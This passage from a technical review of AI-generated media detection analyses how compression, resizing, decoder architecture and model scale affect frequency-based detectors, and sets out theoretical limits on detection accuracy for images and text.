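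| Coefficient | Step, quality 95 | Grain not rounded to zero | Step, quality 75 | Grain not rounded to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest horizontal wave | 1 | 80% | 6 | 13% |
| Middle of the range | 3 | 45% | 15 | 0.02% |
| Finest pattern | 10 | 1.2% | 50 | 0% |

If a generator had left the grain out completely, all of these coefficients would be zero before compression. At quality 95, a detector could still find the difference at low and middle frequencies. At quality 75, the photograph has lost nearly all of its grain too, so little difference remains. Strong edges survive much better, and one that contributes 60 to the finest coefficient still contributes 50 after compression at quality 75. The loss of grain helps to explain why light compression hurt PatchCraft and RippleNet so much, since both rely on small differences between neighbouring pixels.

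Shrinking an image removes high frequencies more directly. Halving its width and height leaves room for only the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, so three quarters of the coefficients disappear. The lost frequencies include the very end of the spectrum, where Li and colleagues measured a rise. If the software averages each 2 × 2 block, independent grain also loses three quarters of its variance.

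Resizing an image may shift the frequencies of the traces that survive. If a decoder pattern repeats every eight pixels, halving the image's width and height makes it repeat every four. Its lowest-frequency peak then moves from 1/8 to 1/4 of a cycle per pixel, and a detector trained to find it at the old position can miss it. Enlarging an image also moves the peaks but doesn't discard detail. Chen and colleagues found that every detector they tested handled enlargement better than shrinking.

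Social platforms typically compress and resize uploaded images, and may also crop them. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that platforms don't disclose how they process images, so developers can't simply reproduce it when training detectors.

### Scores before and after processing

A before-and-after comparison can be misleading if the two classes start in different formats. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a score based on how accurately Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reconstructs an image. On 1,500 GenImage pictures, compression at quality 50 seemed to improve the score's AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression initially changed them less than it changed the generated images.

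Zhou and Wang then saved every image at quality 95 before applying stronger compression. The best version of the score now declined as expected, from 0.835 to 0.790 at quality 70 and 0.775 at quality 50. A weaker version still improved slightly, almost entirely because compression had an unusual effect on BigGAN's small images. The initial resizing had a much larger effect. For BigGAN, the best version's AUC was 0.911 when they resized images to 512 pixels and 0.528 when they kept the original size.

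Zhou and Wang also tested a score that adds noise to an image and measures how much its DINOv2 embedding changes. The method relies on photographs changing less than generated images, but Sonoda and Srinivasan found the opposite with CLIP. Zhou and Wang got both results from the same network. With very weak noise, photographs changed less than images from all seven generators. With noise 30 times as strong, they changed more than images from six of the seven, and the AUC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 0.149. A developer therefore has to check whether photographs or generated images change more at each noise level and for each family of generators.

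The format mismatch persists in newer collections. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of images containing text, the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 are PNG files, while some of the real images are JPEGs. Blurring the images hardly affected the NPR detector, but compression and lower resolution reduced its accuracy. Blurring should also have reduced its accuracy if NPR relied only on the finest detail. Part of its success may therefore come from the file format.

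*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that results on clean generator output may not carry over to compressed images, screenshots and photographs of screens. Two 2025 collections allow direct comparisons by including images both before and after real processing:

- *TrueFake* (2025) contains 60,000 real and generated images that its creators shared through Facebook, X and Telegram, which produced 180,000 processed copies.
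- *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a set of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Its creators sent each image through messaging and social apps two to six times, and also photographed the images from screens and projections.

To measure the effect of repeated sharing, Guillaro and colleagues collected 1,400 copies of real and generated images that had gone viral. Accuracy fell within a day of the first post. Most earlier detectors then stayed below 70%, and the best reached about 75%. Their own detector remained at about 92% after many days, a few points below its laboratory result. Training on distorted images probably accounts for much of its advantage over the others.

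The broadest recent comparison is by Xu and colleagues, who tested 11 trained detectors on 24 collections. The highest mean AUC was 0.940. They then varied the formats of real and generated images independently. With the least favourable pairing, no trained detector exceeded 0.911, while SaySee fell from 0.982 to 0.946. Fair formats and compression therefore don't eliminate the evidence in generated images, but the detectors that hold up best don't seem to need the pixel-level noise. (Speech may be similar, since SONAR ranked clips in nearly the same order after a codec had regenerated their hiss.)

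### Teaching detectors to rely less on fine detail

In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors fail on new generators and on processed images for the same reason. Each generator and each kind of processing changes the high frequencies in its own way, so a detector that has memorised one generator's high-frequency pattern will have trouble with both.

Four networks were trained to recognise faces generated by ProGAN, using images without their high frequencies. Accuracy on ProGAN fell as more of the spectrum was removed. But two of the networks, ResNet18 and Xception, got considerably better at detecting StyleGAN faces, as well as ProGAN faces that had been compressed or otherwise altered. In a separate experiment with a small network, accuracy on StyleGAN and on altered images improved for about six passes through the training data and then declined.

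Liu and colleagues attribute this decline to the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. However, as in the experiments by Rahaman and colleagues, that tendency doesn't concern the frequencies within an image. Ordinary overfitting to ProGAN could produce the same decline. The filtering experiment is better evidence, though filtering helped only half of the networks and the experiment used only GAN-generated faces.

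Random masking is less drastic than removing all the high frequencies. Doloriel, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking*, apply a Fourier transform to each training image, set randomly chosen frequencies to zero, and convert the result back into pixels. The detector then can't depend on any single peak, because that peak may be missing from the next image. At test time, the detector receives unmasked images.

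Doloriel and colleagues also tried masking patches or individual pixels, and rotating or shifting the images. Masking frequencies worked better than any of these on generators that were not in the training data. This makes sense for regular patterns, because masking half of an image's patches leaves the same grid visible in the other half. The advantage remained when they removed parts of the trained network to reduce the computation it needed.

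People who want to hide an image's origin can also change its high frequencies. Liu and colleagues found that adjusting the spectra of generated images to resemble those of photographs made them harder to detect, and that training on the adjusted images made detectors more reliable.

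## Do the errors shrink with larger models and new architectures?

A new generator may have a larger core model, a different generative process or a different final stage, and developers often change all three at once. The core model, such as the diffusion transformer in a latent diffusion model, determines the content. The final stage, usually a decoder, produces the pixels or sound samples. The proposed causes lead to different predictions about how each change affects the errors.

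| Proposed cause | Larger core, more data and training | New generative process | New final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning of weak detail | Error shrinks | Depends on the noise and the loss | Little change, unless it trains together with the core |
| Averaging under squared error in the decoder | No change | No change | Error shrinks if the new stage gets more information or generates detail at random |
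| Upsampling and activations in the decoder | No change | No change | Pattern moves, weakens or disappears |
| Noise schedule and sampler | Little change | Error changes, as with EqualSNR | No change |
| Truncated sampling and post-training (text) | No change | No change if the settings stay the same | Not applicable |
| Badly matched test data | No change | No change | No change |

### Why latent diffusion models share traces

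Many latent diffusion models use the same kind of decoder, and some use exactly the same one. Developers usually train the autoencoder first, then freeze it and train the core on its compressed grids. Shirvani describes the same two stages for VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that represents an image as discrete tokens. The core can therefore grow a hundredfold without any change to the decoder, and even a perfect core would leave the decoder's errors in the picture.

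Passing real photographs through an autoencoder shows the size of these errors without involving a core. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* with photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a standard image classifier on the copies, then tested it on untouched photographs. They repeated the test with low-pass filtering, which keeps only coarse structure, and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail.

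| Training images | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, low-pass | Accuracy, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Copies, Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Copies, SDXL autoencoder | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Copies, FLUX autoencoder | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Classifiers learned coarse structure nearly as well from the autoencoders' copies as from the originals, but accuracy on fine detail fell by about 14 points. The three autoencoders did equal damage, even though FLUX's stores 16 numbers for each block of 8 × 8 pixels and the other two store only 4. If averaging were the main problem, the extra information should have helped. But accuracy measures lost detail only indirectly, because it also falls if a decoder adds a regular pattern that photographs lack and the classifier learns to rely on it.

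In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, in which a model replaces part of a picture. Latent diffusion passes the whole picture through the autoencoder, so the spectrum changes even in the unedited background. Nebioglu et al. attribute 97% of the background change to the autoencoder.

### The exact decoder matters

An image from a latent diffusion model changes very little when it passes through that model's autoencoder. The core produces a grid z, and the decoder D turns it into an image x = D(z). Encoding x gives roughly z, and decoding that result gives roughly x. A photograph didn't come from such a grid, so it changes more.

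Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, turned this into a test that needs no training. If R(x) is the image after another pass through the autoencoder and φ is an embedding from DINOv3, the score is

s(x) = −log(1 − cos(φ(x), φ(R(x)))),

and a high score means that the image hardly changed. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of DINOv3. On GenImage, the AUC was 0.78 at layer 16 and 0.52 at the last layer, which most detectors of this type use.

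Pandey then tried eight autoencoders on Synthbuster, a collection in which every generated image has a corresponding photograph. The photographs are much larger than the generated images, so Pandey either shrank or cropped them to the same size. The table shows the share of generated images that the test caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Generator | Own decoder, shrunken photographs | Close relative, shrunken photographs | Own decoder, cropped photographs | Close relative, cropped photographs |
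|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% | 94.5% | 42.0% |
| SDXL | 100% | 7.0% | 100% | 30.5% |

SDXL's developers published two versions of its autoencoder whose weights differ only slightly. Pandey first tried the wrong one and looked for the other only after the prediction for SDXL had failed. Fine-tuning the decoder a little would therefore be enough to escape this test, but enlarging only the core would not.

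DALL·E 3 uses the same compressed grid as Stable Diffusion but has its own decoder, which adds random noise. When the photographs were shrunk, no autoencoder detected more than 34.5% of DALL·E 3's images. Pandey suggests that the noise prevents an autoencoder from reproducing these images closely, but didn't test this. If so, a decoder that generates fine detail at random, as the argument about squared error implies it should, would also remove this trace.

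The trace is also fragile. Pandey trained a small classifier on the DINOv3 embeddings of photographs and their autoencoder copies. Shrinking the test images to three quarters of their width and compressing them at JPEG quality 75 lowered its detection rate by 22.5 percentage points, and a mild blur lowered it by 26.8. The detection rate of a detector trained on generated images fell by at most 8 points under the same kinds of processing. On images collected from the web, the detection rate was no higher than 37% for any of the eight autoencoders.

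### Detection by architecture

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, looked for traces that whole types of architecture might share. They sorted 21 generators into four groups by the component that produces the pixels:

- a VAE decoder, as in Stable Diffusion and FLUX
- a decoder for discrete tokens, as in Emu3 and LlamaGen
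- a diffusion denoiser, as in GLIDE and PixelFlow
- a single network that does everything, as in GANs

This grouping differs from the usual one. For example, MAR is an autoregressive model, but a denoiser produces its pixels.

Liu and colleagues passed photographs through one component from each of the first three groups. They then fine-tuned DINOv3 to distinguish the copies from the originals and tested it on images from complete generators. The table gives its accuracy for five generators, with each generator's final component in brackets.

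| Component used to make the training copies | DALL·E 2 (denoiser) | GLIDE (denoiser) | Emu3 (token decoder) | HiDream (VAE decoder) | FLUX (VAE decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE decoder | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Token decoder | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Denoiser | 99.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 89.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 copies from each | 99.8% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.0% |

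Copies made by the decoder are enough to train a detector, and 300 of them worked nearly as well as the full set. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 fine-tuned on satellite images was also easy to detect, as we would expect if fine-tuning the model's core does not change the decoder.

A detector trained on one type of component usually did equally well on the others, so the results don't show that each type has its own trace. HiDream is the main exception, but even there, a detector trained on copies from its own decoder was only 90.5% accurate, compared with 99.2% for one trained on copies from Stable Diffusion 2.1's decoder.

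Image size may account for part of this. More than half of the tests paired Synthbuster's photographs, which are over 4,000 pixels wide, with much smaller generated images. Pandey's trained classifier also used DINOv3 and copies from a Stable Diffusion autoencoder. On images of matched size, it caught only 35% of GLIDE's pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But Pandey kept DINOv3 frozen, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all of it, and this difference could also explain the gap.

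### Generators that work directly on pixels

Pixel-space diffusion transformers have no pretrained autoencoder. As *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains, the transformer processes tokens made from the noisy image, and an output network trained with it converts the result into pixels. The whole generator is therefore trained together, so if slow learning causes the errors, a larger model with more training should have smaller ones.

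The output network can still leave a pattern. JiT has the simplest kind, a linear layer that turns each token into a patch of pixels independently of the neighbouring patches. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compared several output networks using the same core and training setup, and included FLUX's autoencoder for reference. JiT's output layer left a visible grid at the patch boundaries. A small convolutional network, which lets neighbouring patches interact, gave smoother transitions. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, an error that repeats in every patch creates peaks in the spectrum at multiples of 1/16 cycle per pixel, much like those from a decoder.

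Removing the decoder doesn't guarantee the right amount of noise either. JiT has no decoder but still has a large high-frequency deficit, and the designers of newer models don't necessarily want that noise back. Ma and colleagues present DeCo's reduced sensitivity to camera noise in the training photographs as an advantage, because that noise harms learning. In their comparison, DeCo had a better FID than JiT (31.35 versus 39.06). A developer who judges models by FID could easily choose a design that leaves out more of the noise.

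The evidence is mixed on whether images from pixel-space models, which work on pixels, are harder to detect. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their company, BitMind, on images from 21 generators. The AUC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them. The two hardest to detect were both pixel-space models: Hourglass, a diffusion transformer, with an AUC of 0.856, and DALL·E 2, with 0.990. However, the DINOv3 classifier of Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva reliably detected images from PixelDiT, another pixel-space model. BitMind's detector may have done worse on pixel-space images because its training data contained few of them.

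The boundary between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. *PixelDiT2* (2026) generates pixels directly but conditions its denoiser on features from a frozen vision encoder. It also cites evidence that training a model on compressed grids and then adapting it to pixels can work better than training on pixels from the start.

### Autoregressive image models

Autoregressive image models replace the diffusion process, but most still need a decoder to turn tokens into pixels. Each token is usually an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors. The encoder replaces the vector for each part of the image with the nearest entry. *D³QE* (2025) argues that a codebook of limited size can't cover the many rare local patterns in photographs. Its detector uses the resulting errors, together with statistics on how often images use each entry.

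Tokens can hold very little noise, as a rough calculation shows. If a codebook has 16,384 entries and each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, a token can hold at most log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, or 0.055 bits per pixel. Film grain with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels has an entropy of about 3 bits per pixel, so the tokens could hold less than 2% of it even if they held nothing else. The decoder has to generate the rest or leave it out. A larger core can choose better tokens but can't change this limit.

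Some newer models use continuous tokens, which have no codebook. *NextStep-1* (2025) describes one such model and reports that the autoencoder's reconstruction quality limits the quality of the generated images, particularly in fine detail and texture. The model produced its best images with an autoencoder trained with strong noise added to the tokens, although the core's loss was highest with that autoencoder. Developers often use the core's loss to track progress as models grow, but this result shows that it can be a poor guide even to overall image quality.

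An autoregressive model that draws each pixel at random from its predicted probabilities could in principle reproduce noise correctly without a decoder. None of the generators that Liu and colleagues name in their tests works this way.

### Are newer image models worse at fine detail?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, they generated 100,000 pictures, trained a classifier only on those pictures, and tested it on real photographs. These are some of the results for models prompted with only the class name.

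| Source of training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2024 | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% |

The accuracy of classifiers trained on generated pictures mostly fell with each generation of models, largely because newer models produce less varied pictures from short prompts. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was 97.9% accurate on new pictures from the same model, so it had learned its training data well, but that data covered only a narrow range of what photographs show. Detailed captions made the pictures more varied and raised accuracy.

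With filtered images, the classifiers trained on generated images came closer to the accuracy of those trained on real photographs when they used coarse structure than when they used fine detail. Detailed captions also helped much less with fine detail than with coarse structure. Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that newer models produce worse high-frequency detail than older ones, even though their composition has improved.

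This is only weak evidence about noise. The researchers shrank every picture to 256 × 256 pixels before training. Most were originally 512 pixels wide, so this removed the top half of the frequencies along each axis, including the part of the spectrum with the tail uplift. A classifier also can't learn to recognise a goldfish from random grain, so a generator with varied textures could do well on this test without producing any grain, and perfect grain wouldn't make up for monotonous textures.

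Newer models also tend to put the main object in front of a plain or blurred background. These pictures contain less texture, so a comparison of average spectra could show missing high-frequency power even if the model reproduced every texture correctly.

### The scientific-image study

*Scientific Image Synthesis* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite kind of error when comparing the spectra of generated diagrams with those of real figures from physics problems. The diagrams from all 11 systems tested, including GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana Pro and a version of FLUX.2, had more high-frequency energy than the real figures.

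The real figures are a poor standard for this comparison. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to printing imperfections, scanning noise and paper texture, which the generated diagrams lack. But noise and paper texture normally add high-frequency energy, so the blur from printing, scanning or later processing must have removed more than they added.

Three of the 11 systems apparently write plotting code, which ordinary software turns into a diagram, rather than generating pixels directly. That software has no upsampling layers and doesn't learn noise, yet its diagrams showed the same excess. The result therefore reflects the condition of the real figures more than errors in neural networks. A fairer test would compare the generated diagrams with clean digital originals, or print and scan both sets.

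### Fixed detectors and newer generators

Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of BitMind's detectors on a fixed set of recent media. The set includes video clips from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6.

| Detector version | AUC, images | AUC, video |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest (November 2025 for images) | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| Intermediate | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| Newest | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Only the oldest version was trained without examples from these generators. The later improvement suggests that the new media still contain plenty of evidence that they are synthetic, and that the old detector had not learned to use it. But we can't tell from the experiment whether newer generators leave less evidence than older ones, because it doesn't test the same detector on older media of the same kind. The image detector also shrinks every picture to 384 × 384 pixels, and further for some of its networks,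 so its scores reveal little about pixel-level noise.

In music, a shared decoder seems to matter more than release date, judging by which unfamiliar generators the peak detector in *MUSEBENCH* could handle.

The video generators that Miyachi and Uys name and the newest image generators in Lin and colleagues' test all date from 2025. These results don't establish how well the leading image and video systems of late 2026 reproduce noise, and neither study measured speech.

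### What happens when only the size changes?

Comparing models of different sizes from one family is more informative than comparing models by date. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has about three times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but its pictures were less useful for training classifiers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size on noise errors, because the two architectures differ somewhat and the classifiers' accuracy on unfiltered photographs doesn't measure noise.

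Listeners rated the smallest and largest vocoders in You et al. almost equally, but listeners may not notice errors that a detector can measure.

The best evidence comes from text, where errors in base language models seem to shrink with scale. Cao and colleagues found that errors in entropy shrank, though slowly in prose. In LeBrun and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language, more data helped more than a larger model did.

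None of these studies varies the size of an image or audio generator, holds everything else constant and measures the noise directly. Such an experiment would train the same core at four or more sizes, with the same decoder, sampler, prompts and training data. The researchers would compare uncompressed output with real signals of the same size and format, and measure both the power in each frequency band and the way bands vary together. They could then fit the error at each model size N with a curve such as

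E(N) = E∞ + aN^(−b),

where E∞ is the error that would remain in an infinitely large model. Suppose the error in one band is 4 dB, then 2.5 dB, then 1.75 dB, with each model ten times as large as the one before. The improvement halves each time, so the error would level off at 1 dB. Passing real signals through the decoder gives a separate estimate of that limit. If the two agree, the decoder probably causes the remaining error, and a larger core won't remove it.

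The next step would be to change only the final stage, as the study of pixel-space output networks did, and then only the generative process. A second set of runs, varying the amount of training data at a fixed model size, would separate the effect of data from that of parameter count.

Researchers should also test each version with two detectors, one fixed and one retrained on that version's output. If only the fixed detector gets worse, the traces have changed but are still there. If the retrained detector gets worse too, the traces have probably become weaker. For text, researchers would need to use base models from one family and sample from their full distribution, because truncation and post-training would hide the effect of size.

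## How long could a small statistical difference support detection?

Suppose that larger models reduce the error in the top octave of an image until it levels off at about 1 dB, as in the scaling example. Generated images then have about 20% less power in that octave than photographs. The octave holds roughly 5% to 14% of a photograph's variance, so the whole image loses 1% to 3% of its variance, and few viewers would notice. A detector might still detect the difference, because it can combine evidence from tens of thousands of coefficients.

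### How small errors add up

Suppose a Fourier coefficient has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, and its variance in generated images is r times its variance in photographs. A detector that knows both distributions can compare how probable each one makes the value it observes. For generated images, the average logarithm of that probability ratio is the KL divergence,

½(r − 1 − ln r) nats.

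The divergence depends only on the ratio of the variances, r, so a very weak coefficient provides as much evidence as a strong one with the same ratio. At r = 0.8 the divergence is 0.0116 nats, which would shift even odds to about 50.3 to 49.7.

If the coefficients are independent, their divergences add up. An image 256 pixels wide has about 38,600 independent values in its top octave, which gives a total of about 450 nats. If compression leaves only 1% of those values usable, the total is about 4.5 nats, equivalent to odds of nearly 90 to 1. The table also gives the AUC of the best possible detector.

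| Generated variance ÷ real variance | Total for 38,600 values (nats) | Best AUC | Total for 386 values (nats) | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 447 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 103 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

For small errors, the divergence is about (1 − r)²/4, so halving the error cuts the evidence to a quarter. On these assumptions, a 1% error in variance would still be fairly easy to detect in an uncompressed image, but even a 5% error would be hard to detect in a heavily compressed one.

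### When photographs differ from one another

The calculation assumes that the values are independent and that the detector uses the true distribution for real images. Photographs satisfy neither assumption very well. A picture of foliage has more power throughout the top octave than a picture of a wall, so the coefficients within one picture tend to be strong or weak together.

Suppose the power in the octave varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 3 dB. A deficit of 1 dB is then only a third of a standard deviation, and a detector that measures power alone has an AUC of 0.59. Extra pixels wouldn't help, because the detector already measures the power precisely but can't distinguish a deficit caused by the generator from low power in a picture of a wall.

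The detector therefore has to estimate how much fine detail this particular picture should contain. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues do something similar with a lossless coder when they subtract the expected number of bits from the actual number. If the detector could predict the power from the rest of the picture to within 0.3 dB, the AUC in this example would rise from 0.59 to 0.99.

### How overlap limits every detector

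Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to any detector, however clever. It uses the total variation distance between the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q,

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible items. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no item can come from both. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. One such event is that the detector flags the item, so the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives

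AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and generated items is 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 21% of generated items. Catching 90% at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder as language models improve and their output comes closer to human text. In one of two supporting experiments, small networks learned three-token sequences from an artificial language, and the larger networks had a smaller total variation distance (TV) from the true distribution. In the other, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in GPT-2's output with those in web text. The estimated TV again fell as the model grew. But reducing the vocabulary to five labels discards most of the information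 in a text, so the true distance could be much larger.

Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) also uses to argue for a limit on text detection, connects this bound to the KL calculation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

This inequality guarantees that no detector has an AUC above 0.6 only if the KL divergence for the whole item is below about 0.022 nats. In the image example with r = 0.8, two coefficients are enough to exceed that threshold. With all 38,600 coefficients, the generator would have to match the real variance to within about 0.15% to stay below it. The inequality is sound, but it guarantees little protection against detection unless the generator is extremely accurate.

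### Collecting more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. For n independent samples, the total variation distance approaches 1 roughly as

1 − e^(−nC),

where C, the Chernoff information, is above zero whenever the two distributions differ at all. If one sample has a TV of δ, the number of samples needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/δ².

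A biased coin shows how detection improves with more samples. Suppose a real coin lands heads 50% of the time and a generated one 60%, so TV is 0.1. The best AUC is 0.55 after one toss, 0.92 after 100 tosses and 0.998 after 400. In the example where photographs vary by 3 dB, using 100 images from one source instead of one image would raise the AUC from 0.59 to 0.99, if the source's subjects were as varied as everyone else's.

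The experiments in the reply are less convincing than the mathematics. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier to recognise GPT-2's writing, and its AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a second independent passage should raise the AUC only to about 0.81. Perhaps some passages appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs.

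The best possible AUC, estimated from counts of word sequences, rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. However, most six-word sequences in a small collection occur only once, so two collections of human writing would also seem to share almost nothing by this measure.

Better evidence comes from existing detectors, whose AUC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered their performance by about 15%, but they still did better on longer passages.

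### Why both results can be true

Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that the two results concern different amounts of evidence. The bound of Sadasivan and colleagues applies to whatever the detector receives, whether one sentence or a thousand posts. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how the total variation distance (TV) in that bound grows as the detector receives more. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the bound pessimistic because it doesn't account for the number or length of the texts.

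More text can't make the best possible detector worse, but Schnell points out that its error doesn't necessarily fall to zero. Sentences in one essay share an author and a subject, so they aren't independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent sentences and found that a detector needs more sentences when the dependence is stronger.

Schnell also argues that there is no single distribution of human writing. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged 11.6%. Another group built detectors for one standardised exam and reported near-perfect results with no disadvantage for non-native speakers. A detector's accuracy may therefore vary between populations of writers.

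Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what follows when the detector doesn't know how a particular student writes. If a share π of students write within a TV of δ of the AI's output, a detector that catches a share β of AI texts has an average false-alarm rate of at least

π(β − δ).

Suppose the writing of 10% of students is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the AI's. A detector that catches 80% of AI texts must wrongly flag, on average, at least 7.5% of the texts that students wrote themselves. If the university limits false alarms to 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI texts. Garland chose these values as an illustration, and nobody has measured them.

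This problem would remain even if language models never improved. A university could reduce it by collecting several texts from each student to learn how that student writes.

### Errors that grow along a series

In the image example, every coefficient has the same error, but when a model builds on its own output, the error can grow as the output gets longer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this in forecasting models, which continue a series of measurements such as electricity demand.

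They treat a series as a predictable trend plus random noise. The model builds the series one value at a time, as a language model builds a text. Many sampling methods favour likely values, which multiplies the noise variance by some factor γ below 1. The model then makes its next prediction from a series that is less noisy than a real one. In the simplest case, where the model's predicted variance at each step equals the variance of the previous step, the variance after n steps is γⁿ times the original. With γ = 0.9, it falls to 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50.

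The theory assumes that the model predicts the true distribution at every step. Under that assumption, the variance shrinks only because of the sampling method, and it wouldn't shrink at all with γ = 1. Cao and colleagues found the opposite trend in base language models, whose predictions become less certain as they generate more text.

Hou and colleagues built a detector that averages the uncertainty of a forecasting model's predictions along a series. They tested it on 64-step forecasts from a model called Chronos.

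| Data | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 data sets that Chronos had trained on | 0.855 | 44.7% |
| 20 other data sets | 0.731 | 28.6% |

Longer series improved detection with one of the two other forecasting models tested. The AUC rose from 0.829 at 96 steps to 0.950 at 720 for Time-MoE, but fell from 0.833 at 96 steps to 0.788 at 768 for Timer. The detector measures the average uncertainty rather than its decline, so a real series that is naturally steady can look generated, just as a photograph of a plain wall can.

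### What developers have reason to fix

Hou and colleagues also prove that the usual measures of forecast error give better scores to models that leave out noise, just as squared error does for vocoders that leave out hiss. A developer who picks the model with the lowest error will therefore pick one whose output is too smooth.

Image developers have similar incentives, because neither FID nor viewers' preferences measure pixel-level noise well. Unnoticed errors could persist for many generations of models because nobody has a reason to correct them.

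Once someone has a reason to correct the error, doing so may take little extra work. EqualSNR needed no larger network, and changing the sampler needs no retraining. A forger also needs to correct only what current detectors measure. In the Gaussian example, reducing the variance error from 20% to 5% lowers the evidence from about 450 nats to 25. That is still ample for detection in an uncompressed file, but if only 1% of the values survive compression, the same reduction lowers the best possible AUC from 0.99 to 0.69.

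Developers can also change imperceptible detail to help detectors. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a neural codec with feedback from one speech detector. Afterwards, several other detectors also did better on the codec's output, although it used no more bits than before.

### When phones process real photographs

The difference can also shrink because real recordings change. If a phone's noise reduction removes 15% of the top-octave power from every photograph, the divergence between these photographs and generated images with r = 0.8 is about 35 nats instead of 450. A detector trained on such photographs could still do very well. But a detector designed for a variance of 1 in photographs and 0.8 in generated images labels an image as generated if its variance is below about 0.89. The phone's photographs have a variance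 of 0.85, so the detector would label nearly all of them as generated.

Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that researchers have neglected this risk. Smartphones take more than 90% of photographs and typically compute each one from several exposures or lenses, often with neural networks. Yet 8 of the 15 detection data sets Keuper and Keuper reviewed took real images from ImageNet, which dates from 2009.

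Six detectors were tested on a few dozen RAW images from two recent iPhones. One that uses the cosine transform classified 50% of them as real, compared with 88% of older iPhone photographs from the web. For another, LGrad, the share was 27%, compared with 74% of the older photographs. Processing may not be the only reason for these differences, because RAW images lack the JPEG traces that many detectors associate with real photographs.

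Keuper and Keuper also photographed the same scenes in good and poor light, since phones process dark scenes more heavily. Poor light reduced the cosine-transform detector's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Of the other five detectors, three performed the same and two improved.

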